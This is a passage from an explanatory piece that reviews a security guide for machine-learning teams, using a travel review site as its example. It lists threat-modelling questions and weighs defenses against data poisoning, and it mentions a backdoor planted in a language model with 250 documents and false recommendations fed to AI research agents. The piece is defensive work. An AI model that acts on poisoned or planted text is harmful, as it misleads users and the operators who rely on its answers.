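| How would you notice wrong outputs that cause no error reports? | Regular questions about individual hotels, with answers checked against evidence that users can't edit |
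| What does trolling look like, and how can you respond? | Examples of trolling and of sincere campaigns, with a response to each |
| How would you attack your own data sources to harm a competitor? | The cheapest attack that someone outside the team could devise, and what now prevents it |
| How could someone trick the service into shutting out legitimate users? | How many false reports would block an innocent account, and how quickly its owner could appeal |

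The guide's recommended defenses have held up less well than its questions. It lists an improved version of reject on negative impact as a defense against targeted poisoning, but the original method was weakest against narrow attacks. The guide also assumes that poisoned examples stand out from the rest, and recommends daily checks for changes in the data. Recent attacks can be much less conspicuous, like the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a language model or the fluent false recommendations that researchers showed to AI research agents. The guide's recommendation to train several models on different samples of the data and combine their answers has held up better, and newer methods with mathematical guarantees against poisoning use a similar idea.

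Marshall and colleagues wrote their guide before chatbots routinely searched the web or kept notes about their users, so their questions focus on training data and on what users send to a model. A team should also ask what text from strangers can reach the model while it answers, and what the model can save from that text. A good answer lists every such source and explains how to delete everything that came from it. Marshall and colleagues also ask whether a team's data suppliers have a way to report a compromise. The travel site should ask the same about itself, and be able to name every partner that copies its reviews and say when each last confirmed a test correction.
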